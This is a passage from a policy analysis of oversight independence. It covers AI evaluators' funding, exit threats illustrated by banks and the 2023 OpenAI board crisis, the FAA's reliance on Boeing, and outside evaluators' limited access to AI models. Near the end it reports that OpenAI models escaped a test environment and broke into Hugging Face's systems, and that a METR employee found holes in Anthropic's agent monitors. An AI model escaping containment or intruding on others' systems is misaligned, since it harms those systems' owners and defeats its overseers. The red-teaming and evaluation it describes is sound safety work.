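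Between 2020 and 2025 the Board made more than 300 recommendations, and Meta implemented about 75% of them, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. That is a respectable record for an overseer with no power to compel, but it is hard to tell how much of it reflects the Board's influence. Meta may have wanted some of the changes anyway, and a board that depends on cooperation may learn to recommend what the company will accept. It would be more informative to know which recommendations Meta rejected or left undone, and whether they were the expensive ones. In the Board's favor, Meta continued to fund it after it criticized the company's overhaul of fact-checking.

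### Who pays the people who test AI models

No law guarantees funding for the private groups that test the most capable AI models, and they have chosen quite different ways to fund themselves.

METR depends on donations. Its supporters include foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract to advise the European Commission's AI Office. It accepts no money from AI companies, and its rules on donations from their employees seem to have become stricter. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in an earlier post, *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, that it was open to donations from individual employees at AI labs, excluding senior decision-makers, as long as they made up no more than half its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of the leading developers.

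Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive or sabotage their users, says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it will generally charge the organizations it evaluates the market price. It argues that evaluators deserve fair pay, as auditors get in established industries. It refuses pay that depends on the result, turns down grants and investments from organizations it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation.

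Those rules are sensible, but the Gujarat audits suggest that they leave a gap. A ban on pay that depends on the result stops a client from buying a particular report. An evaluator may still want the next contract, though, and the client decides who gets it. There is no evidence that this has softened Apollo's findings. But the auditors in Gujarat had a similar reason to please their clients, and nobody could measure the effect until the researchers re-checked the readings.

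Apollo's ties to the industry are also growing. In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission, and raised money from investors, according to Apollo Research (2026). It now sells tools for monitoring AI agents and is prioritizing companies at the frontier of developing or using such agents, so it could evaluate a developer that also buys its software. To protect its mission, Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a director independent of the company and its funders, and it will add another such seat if the board grows to six.

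METR's approach avoids most of this but has other problems. Donors can lose interest. Apollo Research's *18 Month Update* (2024) reports that at the end of 2024, when Apollo still relied on philanthropy, its leaders were spending much of their time on fundraising. A few funders can also come to dominate. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, lists on its *Funders* page a $22.7 million grant in October 2026 from a single philanthropic organization, Coefficient Giving. Many donors in this field give because they worry about AI risk, so an evaluator that kept reporting reassuring results might find it harder to raise money, which could bias it against the developers. Independence also costs more because METR has to compete with the developers' salaries to hire researchers who can follow how they train their models.

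### What they depend on besides money

METR takes no payment from developers, but it uses large amounts of their free "tokens," the units of text by which companies bill for the use of their models. Donors can pay for tokens instead. In July 2026, for example, Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $600,000 specifically for computing. But METR also needs permission to test unreleased models, which only their developers can grant.

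METR made concessions to the AI companies it was assessing even though its funding was independent of them. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how they used them. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements, but any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information. METR wrote that its need for good relationships affected its judgments, including how hard it pushed back when companies wanted material removed. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor important to its conclusions. METR stands by those conclusions.

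OpenAI's new pilots show the same dependence. In November 2026 it agreed to let staff from four outside groups, including METR and Apollo, work inside the company. Apollo is sending six people for four months and secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that by early December Apollo had used this right to disclose that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. Being able to object publicly has some value, but it is a weak substitute for a right of access.

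### Could the Gujarat system work for AI?

The obvious way to apply this to leading developers is to charge them all a levy that funds a common pool. A government agency or another neutral body would assign evaluators, pay them a fixed price and have a second evaluator repeat some of the tests. No developer could then drop an evaluator for being strict. The same system could apply to independent verification organizations, the licensed private checkers that some proposals rely on, if lawmakers stopped developers from choosing their own.

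Some of the Gujarat design would be hard to copy in AI. The experiment could assign auditors at random because there were 42 audit firms in its first year. Only a handful of groups can test a leading AI model well. Developers could reasonably object to giving a rotating set of outsiders access to their most sensitive systems, and an evaluator needs time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex work of this kind.

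Evaluations of AI models are also harder to re-check than measurements of dust in smoke. The amount of dust has a true value, which a second team with the same equipment can find. Two competent teams can disagree about whether a model is deceptive because they designed different tests, or because the model detected that it was being tested. A neutral body could still check whether an evaluator ran the tests it claimed to run and reported all the results, which would catch the cruder failures.

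The pool would also not make developers act on the findings. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a plant's electricity, and the dirtiest plants there reduced their pollution. METR and Apollo can only publish, so changing who pays them would just make their reports more trustworthy.

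## What happens when the overseen organization can threaten to leave?

A textile plant in Gujarat can't easily move to escape a strict auditor, but many banks and software companies can, and so can their employees. An exit threat is a warning by a firm, its staff or its investors that they will leave the overseer's reach if oversight is too strict. The threat can work even if it is unspoken and nobody leaves, because an overseer that expects a departure may soften its decisions in advance.

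### When a threat to leave is credible

Suppose a regulator proposes a rule that would cost a firm $80 million a year. The firm could move to another regulator, whose rules would cost it $20 million a year. Leaving also has a price, such as lost customers, legal fees and staff who refuse to relocate. Let C be the yearly cost of the proposed rule, A the yearly cost of the rules elsewhere, and L the cost of leaving, spread over the years. The firm gains by leaving only if

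C > A + L

A + L is therefore the ceiling on how strict the regulator can be without losing the firm. Here are two firms that differ only in how hard it is for them to leave:

| | Mobile firm | Rooted firm |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of rules elsewhere (A) | $20 million | $20 million |
| Cost of leaving (L) | $30 million | $90 million |
| Ceiling (A + L) | $50 million | $110 million |
| Response to the $80 million rule | Leaves | Complies |

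The ceiling also depends on the other regulator's rules. If that regulator loosened them until they cost only $10 million, both ceilings would fall by $10 million.

The regulator can't observe L, and both firms have a reason to claim that it is low. Suppose the regulator values every million dollars of compliance equally and gets nothing from a firm that leaves. If p is the chance that the firm would stay under the $80 million rule, keeping that rule is worth $80p million on average. A milder rule that costs just under $50 million keeps either firm, so it is worth about $50 million for certain. The regulator should therefore keep the stricter rule only if p is above 50/80, or 62.5%. A rooted firm that would never leave can save $30 million a year by bluffing if the regulator thinks the chance of its leaving is above 37.5%.

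An overseer that gives in once can expect to hear the threat again, so it has reason to hold firm more often than this calculation suggests. It can also look for evidence of intent. A signed lease or an application to another regulator is stronger evidence than a warning in a speech because it takes more money or effort.

AI makes the overseer's position worse in one respect, because the overseer would lose its influence over a developer that left the state, but much of the risk would remain. A polluting factory that leaves stops polluting the state, but people there can still use a departed AI developer's models or be harmed by other people's use of them.

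### Banks that chose their supervisor

US banks have long been able to choose their supervisor by choosing a charter, the license under which they operate. Countrywide Financial, a California mortgage lender with $195 billion in assets, did so shortly before the financial crisis. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervised its national bank, and the Federal Reserve supervised the parent company. In November 2006 Countrywide confirmed that it would move $88.9 billion of assets to a savings bank charter, according to American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS* (2006). That would put it under the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which also supervised Washington Mutual. The OTS approved the change in March 2007. The bank would keep its existing premises, according to the agency's *OTS Approves Countrywide Application* (2007), so leaving probably cost very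 little.

Countrywide said publicly that it wanted a single regulator focused on housing, but internal papers obtained by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission point to other motives. A briefing paper from that July noted that the savings bank regulator rarely did extensive on-site examinations of parent companies and had a reputation as a "less sophisticated regulator" than the Federal Reserve. In August the chief executive, Angelo Mozilo, wrote to colleagues that the Federal Reserve seemed troubled by "pay options" and the savings bank regulator did not. These mortgages, a large part of Countrywide's business, let borrowers pay less than the interest due, so that their debt grew. The OCC's top examiner at Countrywide also told the Commission that Mozilo thought the agency's position on property appraisals would be "killing the business."

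The savings bank regulator had also been recruiting. Countrywide's executives heard about many of the advantages through an "outreach effort" the agency began after it got a new director.

The possibility that lending would move elsewhere also affected the stricter regulators. Susan Bies, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, told the Commission that officials worried about tightening the rules for their own banks while mortgage lenders outside their authority carried on as before. Opposition from the savings bank regulator helped delay joint guidance on risky mortgages for almost a year. Congress abolished that regulator in its 2010 reform of financial regulation, but banks can still choose between state and national charters.

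One lender's emails can't show how common this is. Simply comparing strict and lenient supervisors wouldn't help much either, because banks that pick a lenient one may be riskier to begin with. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoided this problem by using the fixed rotation of state and federal examiners that Seru's work on capture described. State-chartered banks in the rotation usually switch examiners every 12 or 18 months and can't choose who comes next, so a consistent difference between a bank's state and federal ratings must come from the examiners.

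The data cover examinations from 1996 to 2010. Examiners rate each bank from 1 (few concerns) to 5 (extreme concern) on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and exposure to market risk. Federal examiners made 62% of all downgrades, and 73% where the Federal Reserve was the federal partner. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, which reversed some of the federal strictness. Federal and state examiners differed most on management, the rating where examiners have the most discretion.

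Banks also reported more bad loans, held more capital and earned less under federal supervision, which suggests that federal examiners made them deal with problems sooner. States with a wider gap between state and federal ratings had more bank failures, and individual banks with a wider gap were more likely to get into severe trouble later.

CSBS (2012), the association of state supervisors, objected to an earlier draft, pointing out that state and federal examiners share their findings and often settle ratings together, and that the harsher rating is not necessarily the correct one. Coordination is a weak explanation for the differences in ratings, because it should make them more alike. The second point is stronger, since nobody can check a rating against a true value, although the link between leniency and later failures suggests that leniency did harm on average.

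The study is strong evidence that two overseers can apply identical rules differently, but weaker evidence that exit threats are the reason. Agarwal and colleagues trace the leniency mainly to local unemployment and limited resources. But they also found that the gap between the two overseers in a state was related to banks' decisions to enter or relocate there, as the exit model would predict. Few banks in the sample changed charter, perhaps because they didn't care much about leniency or because state supervisors were already lenient enough to keep them.

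### OpenAI, November 2023

The most complete AI example began on November 17, 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit company. It had the formal power to hire and fire the chief executive, and it chose its own members. Investors had no vote, including Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion. Tasha McCauley, one of the four directors behind the dismissal, later testified that she had joined a nonprofit structured "to resist pressure from investors" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

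Much of what is known comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's shift toward profit. It went to trial in spring 2026, and the jury sided with Altman, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The witnesses were not neutral. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist in 2023 and another of the four directors, valued his stake in the company at about $7 billion, according to Wang (2026), in *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He also guessed that OpenAI was paying for his lawyers.

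The four directors had concluded that they couldn't trust Altman. McCauley said he had resisted oversight and lied, and that senior executives had complained about him. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever said he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year. He had waited until several directors left and the majority was no longer "obviously friendly" with Altman.

Sam Altman's dismissal took effect at once, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, left too. Within 24 hours, Microsoft completed the legal work for a new subsidiary so that it could hire both men and any colleagues who wanted to follow. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that matching everyone's pay and shares might have cost nearly $25 billion, according to The American Bazaar (2026). *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) gives a figure of up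 to $29 billion.

On Monday, November 20, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter demanding that the directors resign and that Altman return, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. They wrote that they might otherwise move to Microsoft, which had promised places for all of them. Sutskever also turned against the dismissal and called for the removal of the whole board, including himself. Altman returned four days after the board fired him, and three of the four directors who had voted against him resigned.

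The board legally controlled OpenAI, but the employees could leave and take much of its value with them. During the crisis, the researcher Noam Brown said "there will be no OpenAI left to govern," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023).

In the exit model, Altman's dismissal raised the cost of staying and Microsoft lowered the cost of leaving. Employees had been about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, according to Jones (2023), in *Satya Nadella added $63 billion in market value for Microsoft*. Fortune (2023) judged that the sale was almost certain to fail without Altman, so employees could lose a lot of money whether they stayed under the board or moved to Microsoft. Microsoft's offer to match their shares removed much of the cost of moving. Helen Toner, another of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, testified that Microsoft's involvement "significantly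 increased the credibility of employees' threats," according to Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*. Nadella denied that he had demanded Altman's reinstatement. That may well be true, but his offer still gave the staff most of their leverage.

Nobody tested the threat. The employees wrote only that they "may choose to resign," according to Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*, and signing a letter carries little risk once most of your colleagues have signed. If a few hundred people had stayed, the board might have kept a working company. But the directors had only days to guess how many would leave, and a wrong guess could have destroyed the organization they were responsible for. They did look for an alternative, holding a call that weekend with Anthropic's leaders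 about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, but practical obstacles quickly ended the talks.

Microsoft also influenced the choice of new directors without any formal right to do so. When a lawyer asked Nadella what he could have done if the board had ignored Microsoft's suggestions, he answered, "None." Microsoft proposed 13 or 14 candidates, and none of them got a seat at first. But Nadella objected to one proposed director with ties to Google and another with ties to Amazon, and Luciano-Adams described these objections as vetoes. The old board technically appointed the new one, as OpenAI's current chairman, Bret Taylor, testified, but Microsoft held at least part of the real authority over those appointments.

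### How much was the board's own fault?

Nadella instead blamed the board's defeat on its members' poor handling of the dismissal. He called the episode "amateur city" and testified that he never got a clear account of their reasons, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. He had first worried about possible fraud, a security problem or misconduct. The directors said publicly only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them.

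The testimony strongly supports this criticism. The board did not let Altman or Brockman give their side before acting, and it did not consult Microsoft, other investors or customers, as Field and Lopatto (2026) reported from the trial. Sutskever had written a long memo naming people who could confirm his account, but he had not spoken to any of the people the lawyers asked him about. Asked why not, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He had also expected employees not to feel strongly either way, which was a serious misjudgment because the board's power depended on them.

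The board's silence mattered because publishing specific, documented examples of dishonesty might have made some employees reluctant to follow Altman and Microsoft hesitant to hire him. Instead, employees heard Altman's side. According to McCauley, directors received reports that Altman and Brockman were telling staff that there had been "an evil coup." Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recounts that a later independent review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal, so the board could not easily have appealed to the employees' belief in safety.

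The board would still have been vulnerable if it had acted better, because the employees would still have had a share sale at risk and Microsoft would still have had the money and computers to take them in. Consulting Microsoft before the vote would also have given Altman's allies a chance to stop it. The threat of a brain drain probably did end the revolt, as Fortune (2023) concluded, but the board's poor preparation made the threat much easier to organize.

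### Leaving a country, a test or a verifier

Companies can also threaten governments. In May 2023 Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the AI law then under negotiation. Two days later he wrote that the company had no plans to leave. Leaving such a large market would have been very expensive, so the threat was hard to believe from the start.

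Companies do sometimes carry out such threats when they have little to lose by leaving. Also in 2023, Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada rather than pay publishers under a new law. News was a small part of what people used those services for, and Meta could give it up without leaving the country.

Organizations sometimes warn that a rule could drive people away even when leaving would not avoid the rule. In 2024 OpenAI argued that SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The bill would have covered developers that did business in California wherever they had their headquarters, so moving an office would not have avoided it. The governor vetoed the bill, though his stated objection was that it covered only the largest models.

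Voluntary testing is much easier to leave. A developer that stops cooperating doesn't come under another tester's rules, so A is zero, and L is little more than bad publicity. METR's agreements for its 2026 report removed even the bad publicity by letting companies withdraw silently, which may have been necessary to get them to join.

A system of private verifiers could create another easy way to leave an overseer, since a developer could hire a different verifier while staying in the same country under the same law. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that governments license private bodies to certify that developers meet a heightened standard of care. Developers would choose whether to join, and those that did would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models.

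Ball wants several licensed bodies to compete on cost, standards and methods of checking, because nobody yet knows which approach works best. But they might compete on leniency instead. If complying with one verifier costs a developer $50 million a year and complying with another costs $15 million, and both provide the same legal protection, the developer has a strong reason to choose the cheaper one. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a "race to the bottom" by regulators and industry.

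Even with perfect safeguards, the scheme could demand only so much of developers, because they can decline to join. If protection from lawsuits is worth $60 million a year to a developer, any verifier whose requirements cost more than that will lose the developer. Lawmakers could raise this limit by increasing liability for developers outside the scheme.

### When the overseer leaves

An overseer can also threaten to leave, and for a body that can only give advice, resignation may be the strongest sanction. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board of outside experts. In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against even a limited trial of police drones armed with Tasers. After the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, that month, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced plans to develop such drones for use in schools. Nine board members resigned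 in early June, and Axon paused the project.

The resignations seem to have succeeded, but they may not have been decisive, because the announcement had also drawn wide public criticism. Members can also resign only once, and they then lose their access to the company, which can appoint more agreeable people or do without a board. Resignation therefore works best as a threat, and only if members are free to explain publicly why they left.

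At OpenAI, the staff demanded that the directors resign, and the board lost members who had been willing to confront the chief executive. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at the company, testified that she worried the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience." She left after OpenAI dissolved her team in 2024.

### How to make leaving harder

The most reliable remedy is to apply rules based on where a developer sells instead of where it has offices. To escape a rule, the developer would then have to give up all its profit from that market. A company that earns $2 billion a year there can't credibly threaten to leave over a rule that costs $80 million. This works better for large markets, such as the European Union or the United States, than for small countries. A rule that covers only sales would also miss models that a developer uses only internally.

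Common minimum standards raise the cost of the rules elsewhere. In the earlier example, a shared floor that cost every firm $60 million would raise the mobile firm's ceiling from $50 million to $90 million, so the firm would no longer gain by leaving to avoid the $80 million rule. But governments have to agree on the floor, and any government that refuses can attract firms that want to leave. Industry can also push for a weak common standard. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission described how the international banking rules known as Basel II would let banks lower their capital requirements if they could show they had sophisticated internal risk models.

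Assigning verifiers, as researchers did with auditors in Gujarat, stops a developer from choosing a lenient one. The US also assigns bank examiners by rotation, which has two limits. First, when a strict and a lenient examiner take turns, the lenient one can undo part of the strict one's work. Agarwal and colleagues found that supervision became more lenient when rotation replaced joint examination. Second, a bank can escape the rotation by changing its charter, so assignment works only if the pool includes every available verifier and developers can't opt out.

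A verifier whose license can be revoked has something to lose besides clients. The threat of revocation would be stronger if developers lost their legal protection when their verifier lost its license, because they would then have a reason to avoid a verifier that seemed too lenient. The threat would be weaker if a single verifier certified most of the leading developers, since a regulator would hesitate to strip them all of protection at once.

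California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, took a more direct approach when OpenAI restructured in October 2025 with its nonprofit still in control. He announced that he had obtained a commitment that the company would stay in California. His office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) presents this as one of several concessions won after a year and a half of investigation and extensive negotiations.

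Bonta could get OpenAI's promise to stay in California because the company needed the state not to object to its restructuring. Now that the restructuring is complete, the state has less to bargain with. The promise still makes it harder for OpenAI to use a threat to leave, but its strength depends on what counts as staying. OpenAI could keep its headquarters in San Francisco and move its most sensitive research elsewhere. A future attorney general would also have to be willing to enforce the promise. If the company did move, Delaware's attorney general would keep some authority because OpenAI is incorporated there.

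These remedies would have done little for OpenAI's board in 2023, because the employees were threatening to leave, not the company. California law makes most agreements not to work for a competitor unenforceable, so the board could not have used contracts to keep them. It could have interviewed witnesses and chosen a permanent successor beforehand, and explained its reasons to staff on the first day. The same decision would be harder today because more money is at stake. OpenAI's valuation rose from $86 billion in the planned 2023 share sale to $852 billion by May 2026, so employees would lose far more if a dismissal damaged the company, and a rival would have to pay far more to hire them all.

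## What happens when the overseer depends on the organization for information?

An overseer may have a secure budget and a head who is protected from dismissal, but still approve whatever the organization submits because it knows too little to object. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole modeled this problem in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997).

### Why the better-informed side gets its way

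In the model, one party has the legal right to choose a project and another proposes one. In oversight, these are the overseer and the organization. Some possible projects would be disastrous, so neither side wants to choose without information, and both investigate. The overseer learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the organization with probability e.

An informed overseer makes its own choice. If only the organization is informed, the overseer approves its proposal, and if neither is informed, nothing happens. The organization therefore has real authority with probability

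(1 − E) × e

| Who decides | E = 0.2, e = 0.9 | E = 0.7, e = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| The organization | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Nobody, because neither is informed | 0.08 | 0.03 |

The overseer has the same legal rights in both columns. When E is 0.7, it makes most of the decisions only because it knows more.

These figures hold e fixed, but Aghion and Tirole let both sides choose how hard to investigate. An organization that expects the overseer to overrule it has less reason to investigate its own proposals. If it gains b from its preferred project and investigating costs it ke²/2, its best choice is e = (1 − E)b/k. When b/k is 1.125, the organization chooses e = 0.9 if E is 0.2, as in the table, but only about 0.34 if E is 0.7. Its real authority drops to about 0.10, but in about 20% of cases neither side knows enough to act. An AI developer might similarly run fewer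 safety tests if it expected an overseer to use the results against it.

The model assumes that an uninformed overseer approves instead of blocking. That makes sense if the two sides have similar enough goals that the organization's proposal is usually better than nothing. Suppose 95% of proposals are good and worth 1 each to the public, and a bad one does harm D. Approving blindly is better than blocking if 0.95 is more than 0.05 × D, so D has to be below 19. D is probably that low for a new office building, but not for an aircraft with a dangerous flaw, so an uninformed overseer should refuse to approve the aircraft.

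If the overseer does refuse proposals it isn't informed about, the formula no longer applies. The organization gets approval only when the overseer is informed and favors the proposal, so with E at 0.2 at least 80% of proposals fail, including most of the good ones. But the organization now has a strong reason to raise E. Drug regulation works roughly this way, since a company can't sell a new medicine in the United States until it has given the FDA evidence from trials. The company still has a motive to play down bad results, and patients wait longer for good drugs. Blocking also requires legal power, which most outside evaluators of AI models lack, and the willingness to use it.

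### The Boeing 737 MAX

By law, an airliner can't carry passengers in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies it, so the FAA should withhold approval when it lacks information. But the agency has long relied on manufacturers' employees to do much of the checking. Under a program called Organization Designation Authorization, about 1,500 Boeing employees reviewed and approved Boeing's work on the FAA's behalf, supervised by an FAA office with a few dozen staff.

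The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled in some steep maneuvers. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down by moving part of the tail. In the early design, it could move that part by 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised this to 2.5 degrees and let the software act at low speeds based on readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings set it off on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people.

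The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about Boeing's MCAS software to judge the company's work on it independently. Information about the software had reached separate groups in fragments, and nobody put it together. The panel also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on its employees who worked on the FAA's behalf. A 2020 report from the House Transportation Committee cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents perceived such pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

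Boeing caused some of the FAA's ignorance. In January 2021 the company admitted to federal prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need. That group did not know about the more powerful version of MCAS and agreed to leave the software out of the pilots' manual. A jury later acquitted the one pilot who stood trial. The FAA was poorly informed partly because it had delegated so much and partly because Boeing had hidden information, but it still approved the plane.

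Some inquiries blamed delegation, but a committee of experts appointed by the Transportation Department concluded in January 2020 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process and that delegation should continue. Its support for delegation was reasonable, because the FAA could not easily hire enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft. The FAA's more serious failures were giving up direct review of a system that could crash the plane and not learning how much that system had changed. Congress responded in late 2020 by requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and giving the FAA a say over which employees act on its behalf.

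Better information alone would not have been enough. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency warned pilots but let the planes fly while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came about three months after the estimate. The House committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own specialists at Boeing's urging. Aghion and Tirole's model assumes that an informed overseer acts on what it knows, so it does not account for these failures.

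### Examiners who work inside the bank

An overseer can also learn more by placing its own staff inside the organization. US regulators station examiners full time at the largest banks, where they can attend meetings and ask for documents without waiting for the next inspection.

There is good evidence that banks take less risk when examiners visit regularly. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) studies what happened after the office that supervised savings banks in Texas and nearby states moved from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983. Many examiners didn't move with it, and examinations became much rarer. Savings banks in the district then took more risk than similar ones elsewhere, and more of them failed. The banks' behavior did not cause the move, so the comparison is fairly reliable. The study shows the value of regular examinations,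 but it does not test the value of stationing examiners permanently at a bank.

An overseer's dependence on the organization for information can go wrong, as it did at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis. Staff told Beim's team that examiners deferred too much to the banks, that people were afraid to speak up, and that the long process of reaching consensus weakened findings. One supervisor said, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in."

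The review relied on interviews and had no comparison group of examiners who worked from their own offices. "Capture" may also be too strong a word, since nobody showed that the banks intended it. A simpler explanation is that examiners who need something from the same people every day would rather not annoy them. Carmen Segarra, whom the New York Fed hired in 2011 to examine Goldman Sachs, said the Fed fired her after seven months for refusing to soften a finding about the bank's conflict-of-interest policy. The New York Fed denied this, and the courts dismissed her lawsuit without a trial.

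Regulators can limit this by rotating examiners, but each new examiner then has to learn the bank from the beginning. US law also makes senior examiners wait one year after leaving the agency before they can take a job at a bank they recently oversaw.

### When staff move between regulator and industry

Research is mixed on whether regulators who hope for a job in the industry go easy on it, as people usually assume. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, followed the careers of US banking regulators and found that more of them left for private jobs when enforcement was strict. If banks were rewarding leniency, one would expect the opposite. Banks seem to most want people who understand the rules when enforcement is strict, which may give regulators a reason to favor complicated rules, but not lax ones.

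*The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) also found little sign of general leniency among lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission. Those who later joined firms that defend clients against the commission had, if anything, won tougher outcomes before they left, though there was some evidence of softer results among those who went to firms in Washington.

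Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them and to other firms that might have hired them. The extra patents seemed to be of lower quality, judging by how often later patents cited them.

The difference may come from who sees the overseer's work. A government lawyer impresses future employers by winning hard cases in open court, whereas few people besides the applicant notice a generous patent decision. AI evaluators are in between. Finding a dangerous flaw that the developer missed builds an evaluator's reputation, but only the developer knows what the evaluator agreed to leave out.

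Few people can do this work, and some move between evaluators and developers. Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research before joining OpenAI, and Jasmine Wang led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI in 2025. Moves like these probably help developers test their own models. A developer could also try to buy an evaluator. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire is now one of the four groups assessing OpenAI from inside. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include sensible rules on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, but a ban on individual moves would not stop an acquisition.

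### What outside evaluators of AI models get to see

Developers decide what outside evaluators see. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), evaluators can often only send a model questions through an ordinary software interface and read the answers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls this black-box access. With grey-box access, an evaluator also gets some internal data, such as the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word. White-box access includes the model's full internal workings and the ability to retrain it. The less an evaluator can see, the more likely it is to miss a dangerous ability. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

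Evaluators also get little time. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR (2026) got more access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than black-box users usually do, including a version without safety restrictions and the model's unedited reasoning. But it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post.

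Outside testers with unlimited access to a finished model would still have missed the most serious recent failure. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment inside the company and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the trouble arose long before the stage at which outsiders normally test. Noticing it also depended on the company's monitoring, which testers can't examine if they only question the model.

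Outside evaluators depend on AI developers for information, which is the argument for letting them work inside the developer, much as resident examiners do at banks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early attempts. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They couldn't question the model involved or get direct access to the infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

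In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to hosting evaluators, and Sam Altman then promised them "employee-like access" at OpenAI. The four pilots OpenAI announced in November offer less. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab and one of the four groups involved, states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

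| | Recommended by Charnock and colleagues | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Continuous | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo Research |
| Requests for more access | Granted unless the developer has a specific reason, which it must share | OpenAI decides, and Transluce can publish what it refused |
| Redactions | Sensitive information only, under a narrow right | Intellectual property and other nonpublic information |
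| Results on internal models | Included in the assessment | Transluce can't publish them |
| Unresolved disputes | The board or another oversight body, then a government body if that fails | OpenAI executives and the Safety and Security Committee |

Employees are often the best source on what a company is doing, and the pilots restrict access to them most tightly. If employees whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contact Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz quotes another term that bars Apollo from publishing anything based on employee discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI could reasonably worry that outsiders would publish a stray remark as fact, but the rule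 also gives the company a say over which conversations Apollo can use as evidence. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to staff.

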